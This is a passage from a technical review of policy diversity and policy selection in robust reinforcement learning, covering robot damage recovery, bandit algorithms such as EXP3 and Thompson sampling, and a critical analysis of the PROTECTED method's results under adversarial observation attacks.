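Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, built an archive directly on a physical robot, the four-legged Unitree A1. Their method, URSA, collected five hours of experience on the robot, learned a model of its dynamics, and used the model to train the policy in imagined episodes. The archive holds 4,096 points in a space of postures, and URSA trains a single network to move the robot with the posture each point describes. For each posture, the training maximises forward speed and stability while keeping the robot upright, but it does not require a minimum return.

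They then disabled single joints or whole legs. The robot searched the archive with a Bayesian method that uses each trial's result to decide what to try next. URSA did better than the baselines in five of nine simulated damage scenarios and in three of five on the real robot. In one run with a disabled leg, the robot recovered within eight trials. Each result on the real robot is the median of only two runs, so this evidence is limited.

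The simulations also included DOMiNiC, which trains eight policies under a near-optimality constraint. URSA's repertoire covered a range of joint angles four times as wide as those of the other methods. URSA adapted better to damage to an upper leg joint, but DOMiNiC's constraint helped more than URSA's diversity when whole legs failed.

Grillotti and colleagues mention two weaknesses that may explain this. Because one network produces all of URSA's gaits, many of them are similar and depend on the same legs, so one failed leg can ruin many gaits at once. URSA also spends as much effort on gaits that barely move the robot as on good ones. A robot that loses a leg may be better off with eight strong gaits than with thousands of mostly weak ones. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraint, because the two methods also differ in the number of policies and how they train them.

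### Switching plans during a task

An archive can also help an agent that is stuck in an unchanged environment. *Discovering Diverse Planning Policies for Multimodal Embodied Agents with Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that plan with a large language model and act on what they see. Each policy is a prompt template with editable rules for gathering information, judging progress, choosing actions and reacting to failure.

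MAP-Elites builds the archive of templates. The descriptor measures the share of actions that gather information and how consistently the actions advance the task. A template's quality combines its success rate with its efficiency. New templates come from recombining rules and from rewriting them based on what helped or failed in earlier runs.

If the agent stops making progress, it returns to its latest checkpoint and switches to a template that behaves differently. Xu and colleagues report that the agent succeeds more often and is more efficient than baseline planners on a simulated transport task. Returning to an earlier state is easy in a simulator, but a physical robot can't always undo what it has done, such as dropping a vase.

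### Diversity and non-domination

All the methods for an unknown shift assume that policies which differ in training will also differ usefully after the shift. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis's BipedalWalker results give some indication of how well this assumption holds. In the table below, the second column is the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different policies a collection contains, and the last two columns are the totals from the adaptation tests. Aurora and LSTM-Aurora are archive methods that learn their own descriptors, and DvD-ES evolves a small population for both return and diversity.

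| Method | Effective number of policies | Friction total | Mass total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoQD | 12.2 | 1,430 | 296 |
| SMERL | 5.5 | 496 | 71 |
| LSTM-Aurora | 3.4 | 1,226 | 272 |
| Aurora | 2.9 | 1,309 | 261 |
| DvD-ES | 1.1 | 1,204 | 114 |

AutoQD is the most diverse and adapts best, but the table shows that a diversity score alone is a poor predictor of adaptation. SMERL is the second most diverse and adapts worst of these five. The policies from DvD-ES are almost identical, yet they reach 84% of AutoQD's total when the friction changes. The table covers a single task, and the methods also differ in how well they train policies, so these results can't separate the effect of diversity from that of quality.

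A set of policies can also be behaviourally diverse without being non-dominated, and vice versa. Diversity depends on what the policies do in the training environment, whereas domination depends on how a policy's returns across all the conditions the agent might meet compare with those of mixtures of the other policies.

SMERL rewarded policy 4 in the HalfCheetah table for being recognisably different from the others, but it is almost redundant against the forces in the table. Going by the table's returns, an agent that chose at random between policy 5, with probability 61%, and policy 2 in each episode would average about one point less than policy 4 at forces of 0 and 900, and between 20 and 840 points more at the other four forces. Policy 4 might still be useful after some other change.

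Conversely, the two policies that rely on different sensors visit the same states in training, so SMERL and DOMiNO would not distinguish between them. But both policies are worth keeping if either sensor might fail.

A near-optimality constraint can also exclude useful policies. In the earlier four-policy example, A earns 10 without an attack, so DOMiNO with α = 0.9 would require every policy to earn at least 9. That rules out B, C and D and leaves only A, whose optimality gap is 5. The constraint helps when policies that are good in training tend to remain good after the change, as they seem to have done in URSA's simulations of severe damage, but it hurts when the change favors behavior that earns less in normal conditions, such as moving slowly with a wide stance on ice.

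Diversity is most likely to help when the policies differ in whatever the change affects. A gait that hardly uses the left front leg is useful if that leg breaks, but not especially useful if the floor becomes slippery. Choosing a descriptor therefore partly involves guessing what will go wrong. For example, Grillotti and colleagues point out that leaving the rear joints out of URSA's description of posture would reduce the variety of rear-leg movements and make the robot worse at coping with damage there.

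A designer who can simulate even a few plausible changes has less need to guess. They could train a large, diverse collection of policies, run each one under every change, and use Engelen and colleagues' clustering to keep policies that lose return in different conditions. They would then be using diversity only to generate candidates, and choosing among them by their returns.

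## Choosing among the policies at deployment

When deployment begins, the agent has a fixed set of policies and must run them to find out which one suits the conditions it meets. After each episode, it observes the return of the policy it ran, but not the returns the others would have obtained.

This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and can pull only one arm at a time. Each policy is an arm, and each episode's return is the payout. The selector has to divide episodes between the policy that has done best so far and others that might be better. The right division depends mostly on whether conditions stay the same and, if they change, whether someone is changing them on purpose.

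### EXP3, the selector in PROTECTED

Liu and colleagues assume the hardest case, in which the attacker may do something different in every episode. They use EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm for payouts that an opponent controls. It gives each policy a weight, which is the probability of drawing that policy, and starts with equal weights. Each episode then goes as follows:

1. Draw a policy at random according to the weights.
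2. Run it for the whole episode and record the return R.
3. Divide R by the probability with which the policy was drawn, and add the result to that policy's running total G. The other totals stay the same.
4. Set each policy's new weight in proportion to e^(ηG), where η is the learning rate.

The division in step 3 corrects for how rarely the selector runs some policies. A policy with a weight of 0.1 runs in a tenth of the episodes, but it gets ten times its return R as credit each time it runs. Its average credit per episode is therefore 0.1 · (R/0.1) = R, the same as if it had run in every episode.

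Suppose there are three policies with equal weights, η is 0.5, and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent draws the first policy and earns 0.6. The credit is 0.6 ÷ ⅓ = 1.8, so the policy's weight before normalization is e^(0.5 · 1.8), or about 2.46. The other two policies have totals of zero, so each has a weight of e⁰ = 1 before normalization. Dividing by the sum, 4.46, gives new weights of about 0.55, 0.22 and 0.22.

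If the agent draws the second policy next and earns 0.9, the credit is 0.9 ÷ 0.224, or about 4.0, because the draw was less likely. The weights become 0.23, 0.68 and 0.09. Two episodes are too few to justify such a large change, so real deployments need a much smaller learning rate. For five policies and 800 episodes, a suitable rate under the standard analysis is about 0.02.

The random draw is essential when there is an attacker. If the selector followed a fixed rule that the attacker knew, the attacker could predict which of two policies would run next and choose an attack that reduced that policy's return to 0 while leaving the other's at 1. The agent would earn nothing, even though at least one of the two policies would have earned 1 in at least half the episodes. With a random draw, the attacker has to choose an attack before it knows which policy it will face.

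### What the regret bound guarantees

For a set of K policies and T episodes, Liu and colleagues give this bound on the expected average regret within the set:

2H√(K log K / T).

H is the highest possible return, and the logarithm is natural. With five policies, the bound is about 0.20H after 800 episodes. If returns range from 0 to 5,000, the agent may lose up to 1,000 per episode on average compared with the best policy in the set. After 10 episodes, the bound is 1.8H, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than H.

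The table shows how many episodes the bound takes to reach a given level. The last row has about as many policies as a large behaviour archive.

| Policies in the set | Below H | 0.20H | 0.05H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 330 | 5,300 |
| 5 | 33 | 800 | 12,900 |
| 10 | 93 | 2,300 | 36,800 |
| 13,000 | 490,000 | 12 million | 197 million |

Halving the bound takes four times as many episodes. For the eight-second walking task, 800 episodes take just under two hours and 12,900 take more than a day. The set's optimality gap is added to this loss.

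In practice a selector can be much faster than the bound, which has to hold for every possible sequence of attackers. Suppose the attacker never changes, the best of five policies has an average return 1,000 higher than any other, and each policy's return has a standard deviation of 500. After five episodes with each policy, or 25 in total, the standard error of the difference between two averages is about 316, so the best policy stands out. In Liu and colleagues' tests with unchanging attackers, the selector found the best policy within 800 episodes.

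However, the update rule as Liu and colleagues print it does not always satisfy the bound. Suppose there are two policies and 10,000 episodes. In the first third of the episodes, policy A earns 0 and policy B earns 1 per episode. Then the attacker changes tactics, and A earns 1 while B earns 0. With the learning rate from the standard analysis, A's weight has by then fallen to about one in 300 million, so the agent almost certainly never draws A again. Because B now earns 0, the weights stop changing. The agent earns about 3,200 in total, while A alone would have earned 6,667. The average loss is about 0.35 per episode, far above the bound of 0.024.

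One standard remedy is to draw a policy uniformly at random in a small share of episodes, so that no weight gets too close to zero. The other is to add up shortfalls (1 − R) instead of returns, as the analysis behind the bound does, and to lower a policy's weight as its total shortfall grows. B's weight would then fall each time it earned nothing, and the agent would go back to A.

A selector also changes what the most damaging attack is. If the attacker always does the same thing, the selector will eventually settle on the policy that copes best, so the attacker should try to minimise the return of the best policy in the set:

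min_ν max_{π∈Π̃} J(π, ν).

Liu and colleagues train such an attacker by repeatedly finding the best policy against the current attack and then adjusting the attack to lower that policy's reward. In the earlier four-policy example, an agent with the set {A, B} can earn 7 against a constant attack by using B. Attacking less often does more damage, because an attacker that attacks at random in six out of eleven episodes limits both policies to an average of 5.64.

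### Why the selector needs a small set

Liu and colleagues' combination-lock task, described earlier, shows why a selector cannot treat every possible policy as an arm instead of choosing from a trained set. The agent learns only at the end of an episode whether all its actions were right, so each failure rules out just one of the 2ᴴ possible H-step action sequences. For 20 steps, the agent needs about half a million attempts on average.

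The difficulty comes entirely from the hidden state. If the agent could see when it fell into the bad state, each failure would reveal one wrong action, and it would need at most 20 failures to learn the whole sequence. The problem is hard even if the attacker behaves the same way in every episode.

The difficulty of this search problem implies that no algorithm can guarantee regret of at most a polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps, multiplied by T^α, for any α below 1. The average regret of such an algorithm would be at most that polynomial divided by T^(1−α), which becomes small after a polynomial number of episodes. Most of the policies it had run by then would be nearly optimal, so it would have found the right sequence. But finding that sequence takes a number of episodes that grows like 2ᴴ.

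The impossibility result may not apply to a walking robot, given Liu and colleagues' caveat about small perturbations and smooth dynamics. An attacker could not make a robot that is lying on the ground look as if it were standing.

### When conditions stay the same

Many problems are easier than the adversarial one EXP3 is designed for. A robot's broken joint, for example, stays broken and does not get worse in response to the robot adapting.

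The simplest method is to try every policy a few times and keep the best. Kumar and colleagues did this with one episode for each of SMERL's five policies, a procedure they call "enumerated trial-and-error". It is quick, but one episode can be misleading. If the best policy's mean return is 500 higher than a rival's and each return has a standard deviation of 500, the best policy scores higher in a single comparison only about 76% of the time. With ten episodes each, its average is higher about 99% of the time. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a better search might use gradients, and that a continuous input could replace the fixed number of policies, which is close to what Gaya and colleagues later did with their line of policies.

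This method cannot correct a mistake, because the agent stops comparing policies once it has chosen one. An attacker could also wait until the trials end before attacking.

UCB (upper confidence bound) keeps comparing, but spends few episodes on policies that are clearly worse. A common version scores each policy by

average return + √(2 log t / n),

where returns lie between 0 and 1, t is the number of episodes so far, and n is the number in which this policy ran. The selector runs the policy with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for policies with few trials. Liu and colleagues note that UCB can work well if the attacker is unknown but fixed.

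The bonus in this formula is conservative. After 100 episodes, a policy that has run five times has a bonus of 1.36, more than the whole range of returns. Engelen and colleagues therefore use a version whose margins shrink faster when a policy's returns vary little. Their selector tests the policy with the highest plausible return but recommends the one with the highest guaranteed return, so a promising policy with few trials is tested further before the agent relies on it.

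UCB needs more trials when the policies' average returns are closer together. If returns have a standard deviation of 0.1, telling apart two policies whose averages differ by 0.1 takes about eight episodes each, while a difference of 0.01 takes about 800 each. This is why Engelen and colleagues' selector often failed to find the best of ten policies in 10,000 episodes but lost very little return as a result.

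UCB copes badly with change because it weights old and recent episodes equally. In the four-policy example, suppose there is no attack for 1,000 episodes. A averages 10, and the few trials of B average 4. Then a strong attack begins, and A earns 2 while B would earn 7. Without the bonus, the agent would keep using A until A's average fell to 4, which would take 3,000 more episodes. The bonus makes the agent try B again sooner, but the long history still slows the switch.

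### Searching an archive of thousands

An agent with thousands of policies can't try them all, even if conditions never change. A bandit algorithm that treats each policy separately is no use, as the last row of the table shows. The agent has to use each trial to learn about similar policies as well.

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) introduced such a search, called Intelligent Trial and Error, for a six-legged robot. Its archive held about 13,000 gaits, arranged by the share of time that each leg touched the ground. For each gait, the archive stored the walking speed in a simulation of the undamaged robot.

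The search treats these speeds as uncertain predictions and corrects them with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which nearby points have similar values. Suppose the archive predicts 0.30 metres per second for a gait, but the damaged robot manages only 0.05. The search lowers the prediction for that gait by 0.25. A very similar gait, with a correlation of 0.8 to the first, loses 0.8 · 0.25 = 0.20, so its prediction might fall from 0.28 to 0.08. A very different gait, with a correlation of 0.1, might fall only from 0.27 to about 0.25, which makes it a good choice for the next trial. (These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores measurement noise.)

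The rule for choosing the next gait favours gaits with high predicted speeds and gaits whose predictions are uncertain. The search stops when the robot has measured a speed above 90% of the highest speed the model still predicts for any gait. Trials that are slower than predicted lower this target, so the robot does not keep searching for a speed that the damage has made impossible.

Cully and colleagues tested the search on the real robot 40 times per condition and compared the result with a standard hand-designed gait. The table gives median speeds in metres per second.

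| Condition | Hand-designed gait | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg unpowered | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

For the damaged robot, the median search took eight trials and 66 seconds, and 90% of searches took between 3 and 16 trials. When the robot was missing a leg, the search found a gait that made little use of that leg. A robotic arm with eight joints also recovered from 14 kinds of damage, usually in fewer than ten trials. The hand-designed gait was a weak baseline because it could not adapt. A more informative comparison ran the same kind of Bayesian search directly on the 36 numbers that define a gait, without the archive. This search found no working gait.

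The speed of this method depends on how the archive is arranged. A trial helps predict how nearby gaits will perform only if the damage affects them similarly. This holds when gaits are arranged by how much they use each leg and the damage is to a leg. Cully and colleagues also tried arranging the gaits by the movement of the robot's body, and by six measures picked at random from 63, and report similar results. So the arrangement does not have to match the damage exactly, although the damage they tested always involved legs.

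The search also assumes that the condition stays the same across trials. If an attacker changed its behaviour after each trial, the earlier corrections would become wrong, and the errors would spread to all similar gaits.

### When conditions change

EXP3's regret bound still holds when conditions change, but it compares the agent with the best single policy over the whole deployment. In the example that starts with 1,000 episodes without an attack, B's total return overtakes A's only after 1,200 episodes under attack. Until then, an agent that stays with A has no regret, even though its return during the attack is 2 per episode when it could be 7.

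A selector that has to react faster must reduce the influence of old results, as discounted Thompson sampling does at every step. Ordinary Thompson sampling counts the successes S and failures F of each policy and uses them to form a Beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible success rate is. It then draws one success rate for each policy at random from its distribution and runs the policy with the highest draw. A policy with few trials has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets the highest draw and is tried again.

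The discounted version multiplies every S and F by a factor below 1 before it adds the latest result. With a factor of 0.8, a result from ten steps ago has about a tenth of its original influence, and S + F never exceeds 5. If a policy does not run for a while, its estimated success rate S/(S + F) stays the same, because both counts shrink by the same factor, but its distribution widens. This makes the selector more likely to try that policy again. For example, starting from four successes and one failure, the standard deviation rises from 0.16 to 0.32 after ten steps without a trial.

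With the same discount, A's average return in the example would fall below 4 after seven attacked episodes instead of 3,000. But the selector's estimates would stay uncertain however many episodes it ran, because it bases each decision on the equivalent of five results. Chance can therefore easily lead it to choose a worse policy, and it keeps trying worse policies even if conditions stop changing.

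A selector can also try to recognise the attacker directly. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) reports that earlier network-defence systems used behaviour trees (hierarchies of rules) to switch policies when the attacker's behaviour changed, but assumed that the attacker's available actions stayed fixed.

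### Switching policies on a drone

*Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025) applies discounted Thompson sampling to a simulated drone that must reach a target without hitting moving obstacles. The drone observes the relative positions of the target and the nearest obstacle, and the obstacle's velocity. Its policy adjusts three settings of a path planner, which steers the drone around obstacles as if it were carried by a flowing liquid. The policies were trained with one moving obstacle and tested with four.

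The set contains an ordinary policy and four that Panda and Guo trained against an adversary who interferes with actions. In that training, the action carried out is

(1 − α) · (the policy's action) + α · (the adversary's action),

with α set to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. A higher α gives the adversary more control. The policies therefore differ in how much interference they experienced in training, and nothing in the procedure checks whether one makes another redundant. The tests, moreover, attack observations and not actions.

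The selector uses estimates of future return as feedback instead of the return itself. Each policy has a critic, a network that produces these estimates. Panda and Guo measure the distance d between the distribution of the ordinary critic's estimates on true observations and the distribution of a policy's estimates on attacked ones. The chance that a policy counts as successful is proportional to d_min/d, where d_min is the smallest distance for any policy in the set. A policy with d = 4 is half as likely to count as successful as one with d = 2.

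This measure works only if a small shift in the estimates means a small loss of return, as Panda and Guo assume. But a critic that hardly responds to its input could show a small shift while the drone flies into an obstacle. The critics also trained under different amounts of interference, so their estimates may differ even without an attack. And the calculation requires both the true observation and the attacked one, but a drone in flight would have only the attacked one.

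Panda and Guo trained the selector in simulation, where both observations are available. They used a Frank-Wolfe attack, which follows the network's gradients much as PGD does but takes more conservative steps. They ran 800 steps at each attack strength, raising it from 0.5 to 2.5 in increments of 0.5. These strengths apply to normalised observations, so the strongest attack can shift a reading by 2.5 standard deviations, whereas the usual limit for Walker2d is 0.05.

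The policy with α = 0.3 had the smallest shift at every strength except 1.0, where α = 0.2 had a smaller one. By the selector's measure, there was therefore little reason to switch. An obvious test would be to use the α = 0.3 policy throughout, but the baselines include only the ordinary policy, two methods that train against interference with actions, and a policy trained on attacked observations.

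The tests used two attacks that the selector had not met. One was PGD with 50 steps. The other imitated a hijacker who feeds the drone a false position, by adding a random error of between 0.04 and 0.06 to its position at every step. Panda and Guo report these results:

- Under PGD, the average reward was 50% higher than with existing methods. The number of flights without a conflict was about 5% higher than for the policy trained on attacked observations, and about 10% higher than for one of the action-robust methods.
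- The policy trained on attacked observations was almost as safe as the switching system, and its number of conflicts varied less. It earned less reward because it took less efficient routes.
- Under the false position, the switching system stayed closest to the intended route, and both action-robust methods earned notably less.
- UCB, undiscounted Thompson sampling and a simple rule that usually picks the best policy so far earned about the same reward as discounted Thompson sampling. The discounted version had more flights without a conflict.

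Each comparison covers 100 flights, so a difference of about five could be due to chance. The similar rewards for all four selectors suggest that the choice of selector mattered little here, as one would expect if the same policy was nearly always best.

Panda and Guo also claim more for their selector than their mathematics supports. According to one theorem, the probability of choosing the best policy approaches 1 while the attack stays constant. But with a fixed discount of 0.8, the selector never has more than five results' worth of evidence, so it will keep choosing other policies occasionally. They call the system "antifragile", meaning that it improves under attack, based on another theorem in which the expected reward keeps rising at a positive rate however long the attack lasts. This is impossible if rewards are limited. A selector can at most match the return of the best policy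 in its set.

The drone study also shows the trade-off between two kinds of feedback. A selector that uses returns optimises what the designer cares about, but it needs a trustworthy measurement of them after every episode, and an attacker who can alter that measurement can steer the choice. A critic's estimates are available at every step, so a selector that uses them can switch policies mid-flight, but it may settle on a policy that flies poorly even though its estimates look stable.

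## What the experiments against observation attacks show

Liu and colleagues compared PROTECTED with three policies trained for the worst case, and it had the highest return in 19 of 20 comparisons. Those returns are for a selector that had time to find the best policy in its set. When Belaire and colleagues tested PROTECTED without that time, its return under PA-AD was 23% to 47% lower than the published figures.

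### The original comparison

Liu and colleagues tested a set of five policies on the four usual robots with the usual attack budgets, which range from 0.05 on Walker2d to 0.15 on HalfCheetah and Ant. They compared the set with ATLA-PPO, PA-ATLA-PPO and WocaR-PPO, using trained models from those methods' developers. Because training runs with identical settings can turn out very differently, they trained 21 agents and reported the median agent's average return over 50 episodes.

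Training an attacker can fail too, so for SA-RL and PA-AD, Liu and colleagues trained 108 attackers across many settings and reported the return under the most damaging attacker. Each attacker trained for 5 million steps, or 10 million on Ant.

The table compares PROTECTED with WocaR-PPO, the strongest of the three rivals in most tests. The number after ± is the standard deviation.

| Task | Method | No attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
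|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | WocaR-PPO | 3,616 ± 99 | 2,390 ± 145 | 2,579 ± 229 |
| | PROTECTED | 3,652 ± 108 | 2,526 ± 682 | 2,896 ± 723 |
| Walker2d | WocaR-PPO | 4,156 ± 495 | 3,770 ± 196 | 2,722 ± 173 |
| | PROTECTED | 6,319 ± 31 | 6,085 ± 620 | 5,803 ± 857 |
| HalfCheetah | WocaR-PPO | 6,032 ± 68 | 5,365 ± 54 | 4,269 ± 172 |
| | PROTECTED | 7,095 ± 88 | 5,089 ± 86 | 4,411 ± 718 |
| Ant | WocaR-PPO | 5,596 ± 225 | 3,822 ± 185 | 3,164 ± 163 |
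| | PROTECTED | 5,769 ± 290 | 4,524 ± 79 | 4,312 ± 281 |

PROTECTED's gains over WocaR-PPO are very uneven across tasks. On Walker2d, it more than doubles the return under PA-AD and raises the natural return by 52%. By the task's reward formula, this increase in natural return corresponds to walking at about 5.3 metres per second instead of 3.2. On Ant, the return under PA-AD rises by 36%, but the natural return rises by only 3%. On HalfCheetah, the natural return rises by 18%, but the return under PA-AD rises by only 3%. HalfCheetah is also the task where PROTECTED does worse than WocaR-PPO in one comparison, with a return 276 lower under SA-RL.

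Some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. PROTECTED's return under PA-AD has a standard deviation of 718 on HalfCheetah, four times that of WocaR-PPO. With 50 episodes each, the standard error of the difference is about 104, so a lead of 142 is weak evidence that PROTECTED does better. The evidence is also weak on Hopper under SA-RL, where the lead is 136 and the standard error about 99. The leads on Walker2d and Ant under PA-AD are far too large to be due to chance. These calculations only cover variation between episodes, and the table doesn't show how much the 21 agents differed.

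PROTECTED's natural return on Walker2d, 6,319, is also well above the 5,002 that ordinary PPO policies achieved in Belaire and colleagues' tests. With no attack to adapt to, selecting among policies can reach 6,319 only if some policy in the set performs that well, so part of the gain must come from better training. One likely reason is that each new policy's training starts from the previous policy, so the fifth has had three times as much training as the first. Liu and colleagues did not compare the set with a single policy trained for equally long.

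The experiments also included random noise with larger budgets than usual. With small budgets, PROTECTED was slightly ahead of PA-ATLA-PPO and WocaR-PPO on three tasks and clearly ahead on Walker2d. As the noise grew, its return fell more slowly than theirs. With the largest budgets, it still led on every task except Hopper, where the three methods were nearly level.

### Attackers that switch on and off

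The main argument for a selector is that conditions change, so Liu and colleagues ran PROTECTED on Ant against an attacker that alternated between PA-AD and no attack. In one version, the attacker followed a fixed schedule, with periods from 1,000 episodes down to 100, or alternating between 500 and 1,000. In the other, it switched with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 every 50 episodes, so phases lasted 250 episodes on average at 0.2 and about 63 at 0.8.

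PROTECTED's average return stayed above that of two rival methods in every version. The selector's weights shifted noticeably when the attack started or stopped, so it did not get stuck on one policy, although the printed update rule allows this in theory.

However, this test does not show that PROTECTED did better because it switched policies. On Ant, PROTECTED already has the higher return both with and without PA-AD. If the attacker were active half the time, the figures in the table would average about 5,040 for PROTECTED and 4,380 for WocaR-PPO. A good fixed policy from the set might therefore have beaten both rivals. To measure the selector's value, or regret within the set, Liu and colleagues would have had to compare the selector with the best fixed policy in the set. They describe their curves as the negative of regret, but the curves compare PROTECTED only with other methods.

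Liu and colleagues expected frequent switching to make adaptation harder, but PROTECTED's lead grew as the switching probability rose. Rapid switching may have the same effect on the selector as a steady mixture of attack and no attack, for which one policy is best on average. The selector would then only have to find that policy, which is easier than following each change.

### Set size and the choice of policies

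Liu and colleagues repeated the PA-AD test with sets of three and seven policies. Return rose with set size on all four tasks, and three policies already beat the rival methods. This is encouraging because they proved that some problems need exponentially many policies. But return was still rising between five and seven policies, so the sets of five probably had an optimality gap above zero.

Larger sets are also trained for longer. On every task except Ant, a set of three takes 5 million steps and a set of seven takes 10 million. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of having more policies to choose from and the benefit of longer training. Testing the last policy of each set by itself, or a set of size one, would have helped to distinguish them.

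Liu and colleagues also tested whether any set of policies would do as well. They put ATLA-PPO, PA-ATLA-PPO and WocaR-PPO into a set and used EXP3 to choose among them. The table shows returns under PA-AD.

| Task | WocaR-PPO alone | Set of three rivals | PROTECTED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,579 | 2,627 | 2,896 |
| Walker2d | 2,722 | 3,158 | 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,269 | 4,328 | 4,411 |
| Ant | 3,164 | 3,246 | 4,312 |

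Adding a selector to existing policies helps only a little, except on Walker2d. Most of PROTECTED's advantage on Walker2d and Ant must therefore come from its policies rather than its selector. Liu and colleagues conclude that PROTECTED is consistently better than this stronger baseline, but the baseline scored higher on HalfCheetah under the SA-RL attack, with 5,369 against 5,089.

On Walker2d, the set of rival policies earned 3,158, although its best member had earned only 2,722 on its own. Against a fixed attacker, a selector cannot earn more on average than its best policy, so either the attackers differed or chance played a large part. An attacker trained against WocaR-PPO alone can exploit that policy's particular weaknesses, whereas one facing three policies has to find an attack that harms them all.

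The control shows that PROTECTED's policies are better than three existing ones, but not that the search for non-dominated policies made them better. Five policies trained with PPO or WocaR-PPO from different random starts would be a closer comparison, like the control Kumar and colleagues ran for changed dynamics.

### Why the worst-case return rose as well

PROTECTED did better than max-min training under PA-AD, even though it gives up some focus on the worst case. This surprised Liu and colleagues, who suggest that max-min training often gets stuck at a mediocre policy, as BARPO's developers later argued in more detail. PROTECTED looks for a policy whose returns differ from those of the existing ones, which may push training away from a mediocre one.

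To test this idea, they compared the median agent with the best of 21. If max-min training could reach a good policy but usually failed to, its best agent should be far better than its median one. These are their figures under PA-AD:

| Task | WocaR-PPO, median | WocaR-PPO, best | PROTECTED, median | PROTECTED, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,579 | 3,284 | 2,896 | 3,057 |
| Walker2d | 2,722 | 4,239 | 4,239 | 6,052 |
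| HalfCheetah | 4,269 | 4,579 | 4,411 | 4,533 |
| Ant | 3,164 | 4,273 | 4,273 | 4,406 |

Two entries look wrong. PROTECTED's medians on Walker2d and Ant are 4,239 and 4,273 here, but 5,803 and 4,312 in the main results. The first pair and their standard deviations, 295 and 530, are identical to those for WocaR-PPO's best returns on the same tasks, so a copying error is the most likely explanation. The main figures are probably the intended ones, because they also appear in the comparison with the set of rivals. If 4,239 were correct, PROTECTED's lead over WocaR-PPO on Walker2d would shrink from 113% to 56%, but the difference on Ant hardly matters.

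With the main figures, PROTECTED's best agent earns 94 to 249 more than its median agent, while the difference for WocaR-PPO is 310 to 1,517. PROTECTED's training is therefore much more consistent, which supports Liu and colleagues' explanation. They also say that the best WocaR-PPO agents match PROTECTED's. WocaR-PPO's best agents are slightly better on Hopper and HalfCheetah and roughly equal on Ant, but on Walker2d the best of 21 earns 1,813 less than PROTECTED's best.

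Part of PROTECTED's consistency may simply come from having several policies to choose from. Each agent contains five, and the selector picks the one that performs best. This reduces the number of bad results even if the individual policies are no better than those of other methods. The best of five random draws falls, on average, at about the 83rd percentile. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, PROTECTED's median lies between WocaR-PPO's median and its best result, so picking the best of five WocaR-PPO policies might do just as well. On Walker2d and Ant, PROTECTED's median is above WocaR-PPO's best result, so picking the best of five cannot fully explain the difference.

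### Which attacker the set faced

As described earlier, Liu and colleagues propose an attacker for adaptive agents that minimises the return of the best policy in the set. In describing their experiments, they do not say whether they used it, only that they searched for the best attacker settings for each method and reported the strongest attack.

Belaire and colleagues describe PROTECTED as having one PA-AD attacker for each policy in the set. If Liu and colleagues also trained their attackers against individual policies, the published returns may be too high. Suppose each of two policies earns 2,000 against the attacker trained on it and 5,000 against the attacker trained on the other. Whichever attacker appears, the selector learns to use the policy that attacker was not trained on and earns 5,000. A third attacker might hold both policies to 3,000. It would look weaker than the others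 in tests of single policies, but it would do the most damage to the set.

A single network trained against the whole set could even learn a different attack for each policy. Its input is the robot's true state, which gives some indication of which policy is running if the policies have different gaits. The published test is thorough in that it uses 108 attackers, but using many attackers does not make up for training them with the wrong objective.

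### The same set without adaptation

Belaire and colleagues compared PROTECTED with methods that do not adapt, including their own, A3B, which trains a policy to consider which true states an attacker might have disguised. They object that a self-driving car can't have several accidents while it learns which policy to use, so they tested PROTECTED both without adaptation and after ten episodes of adaptation. Without adaptation, the agent in effect picks a policy from the set at random, because the selector starts with equal weights.

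They averaged over five policies per method, trained from different random starts, with 50 episodes each. For each method, they trained a PA-AD attacker for 500 episodes, which is at most half a million steps. The returns under PA-AD were:

| Task | PROTECTED, no adaptation | PROTECTED, ten episodes | PROTECTED, full adaptation | WocaR-PPO | A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,210 | 3,221 | 2,896 | 2,387 | 2,580 |
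| Walker2d | 4,480 | 5,520 | 5,803 | 3,895 | 4,931 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,331 | 4,522 | 4,411 | 4,148 | 4,478 |
| Ant | 3,103 | 4,186 | 4,312 | 2,779 | 3,205 |

Adaptation matters most on HalfCheetah, where the unadapted agent earns little more than half of what WocaR-PPO does. If the best of the five policies earns 4,411 and a random draw earns 2,331 on average, the other four average only about 1,800. On Walker2d, the other four average about 4,150 by the same calculation, so drawing one of them lowers the reward much less. The unadapted agent still beats WocaR-PPO on Walker2d and Ant.

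The full-adaptation column was probably taken from Liu and colleagues. Its returns and standard deviations match theirs to the last digit on all four tasks, as do the natural returns that Belaire and colleagues give for full adaptation. The two figures in the drop from 4,411 to 2,331 therefore probably come from different laboratories with differently trained attackers. This would explain why the agent seems to do better after ten episodes than after full adaptation on Hopper and HalfCheetah, since more adaptation to the same attacker should not make it worse.

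The results for WocaR-PPO show how much such differences can matter. On Walker2d, its return under PA-AD is 3,895 in Belaire and colleagues' test and 2,722 in Liu and colleagues'. PROTECTED's lead over WocaR-PPO is 3,081 with the lower figure and 1,908 with the higher one.

Ten episodes are enough to restore nearly all the return under PA-AD. This is far faster than the regret bound implies, since the selector can try each policy only twice on average. Belaire and colleagues say that ten episodes are enough on Ant and Hopper but not on Walker2d. Their Walker2d results are mixed, with return rising from 4,480 to 5,520 under PA-AD but falling from 3,887 to 3,410 under MAD. With only two trials per policy, the selector may have chosen the wrong one.

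Ten episodes help less when there is no attack. On Ant, the natural return rises only from 4,620 to 4,747, while the published figure is 5,769. The set's advantage in natural return, one of the main reasons for building it, therefore seems to take longer to appear than its robustness.

### How well the comparison supports its claims

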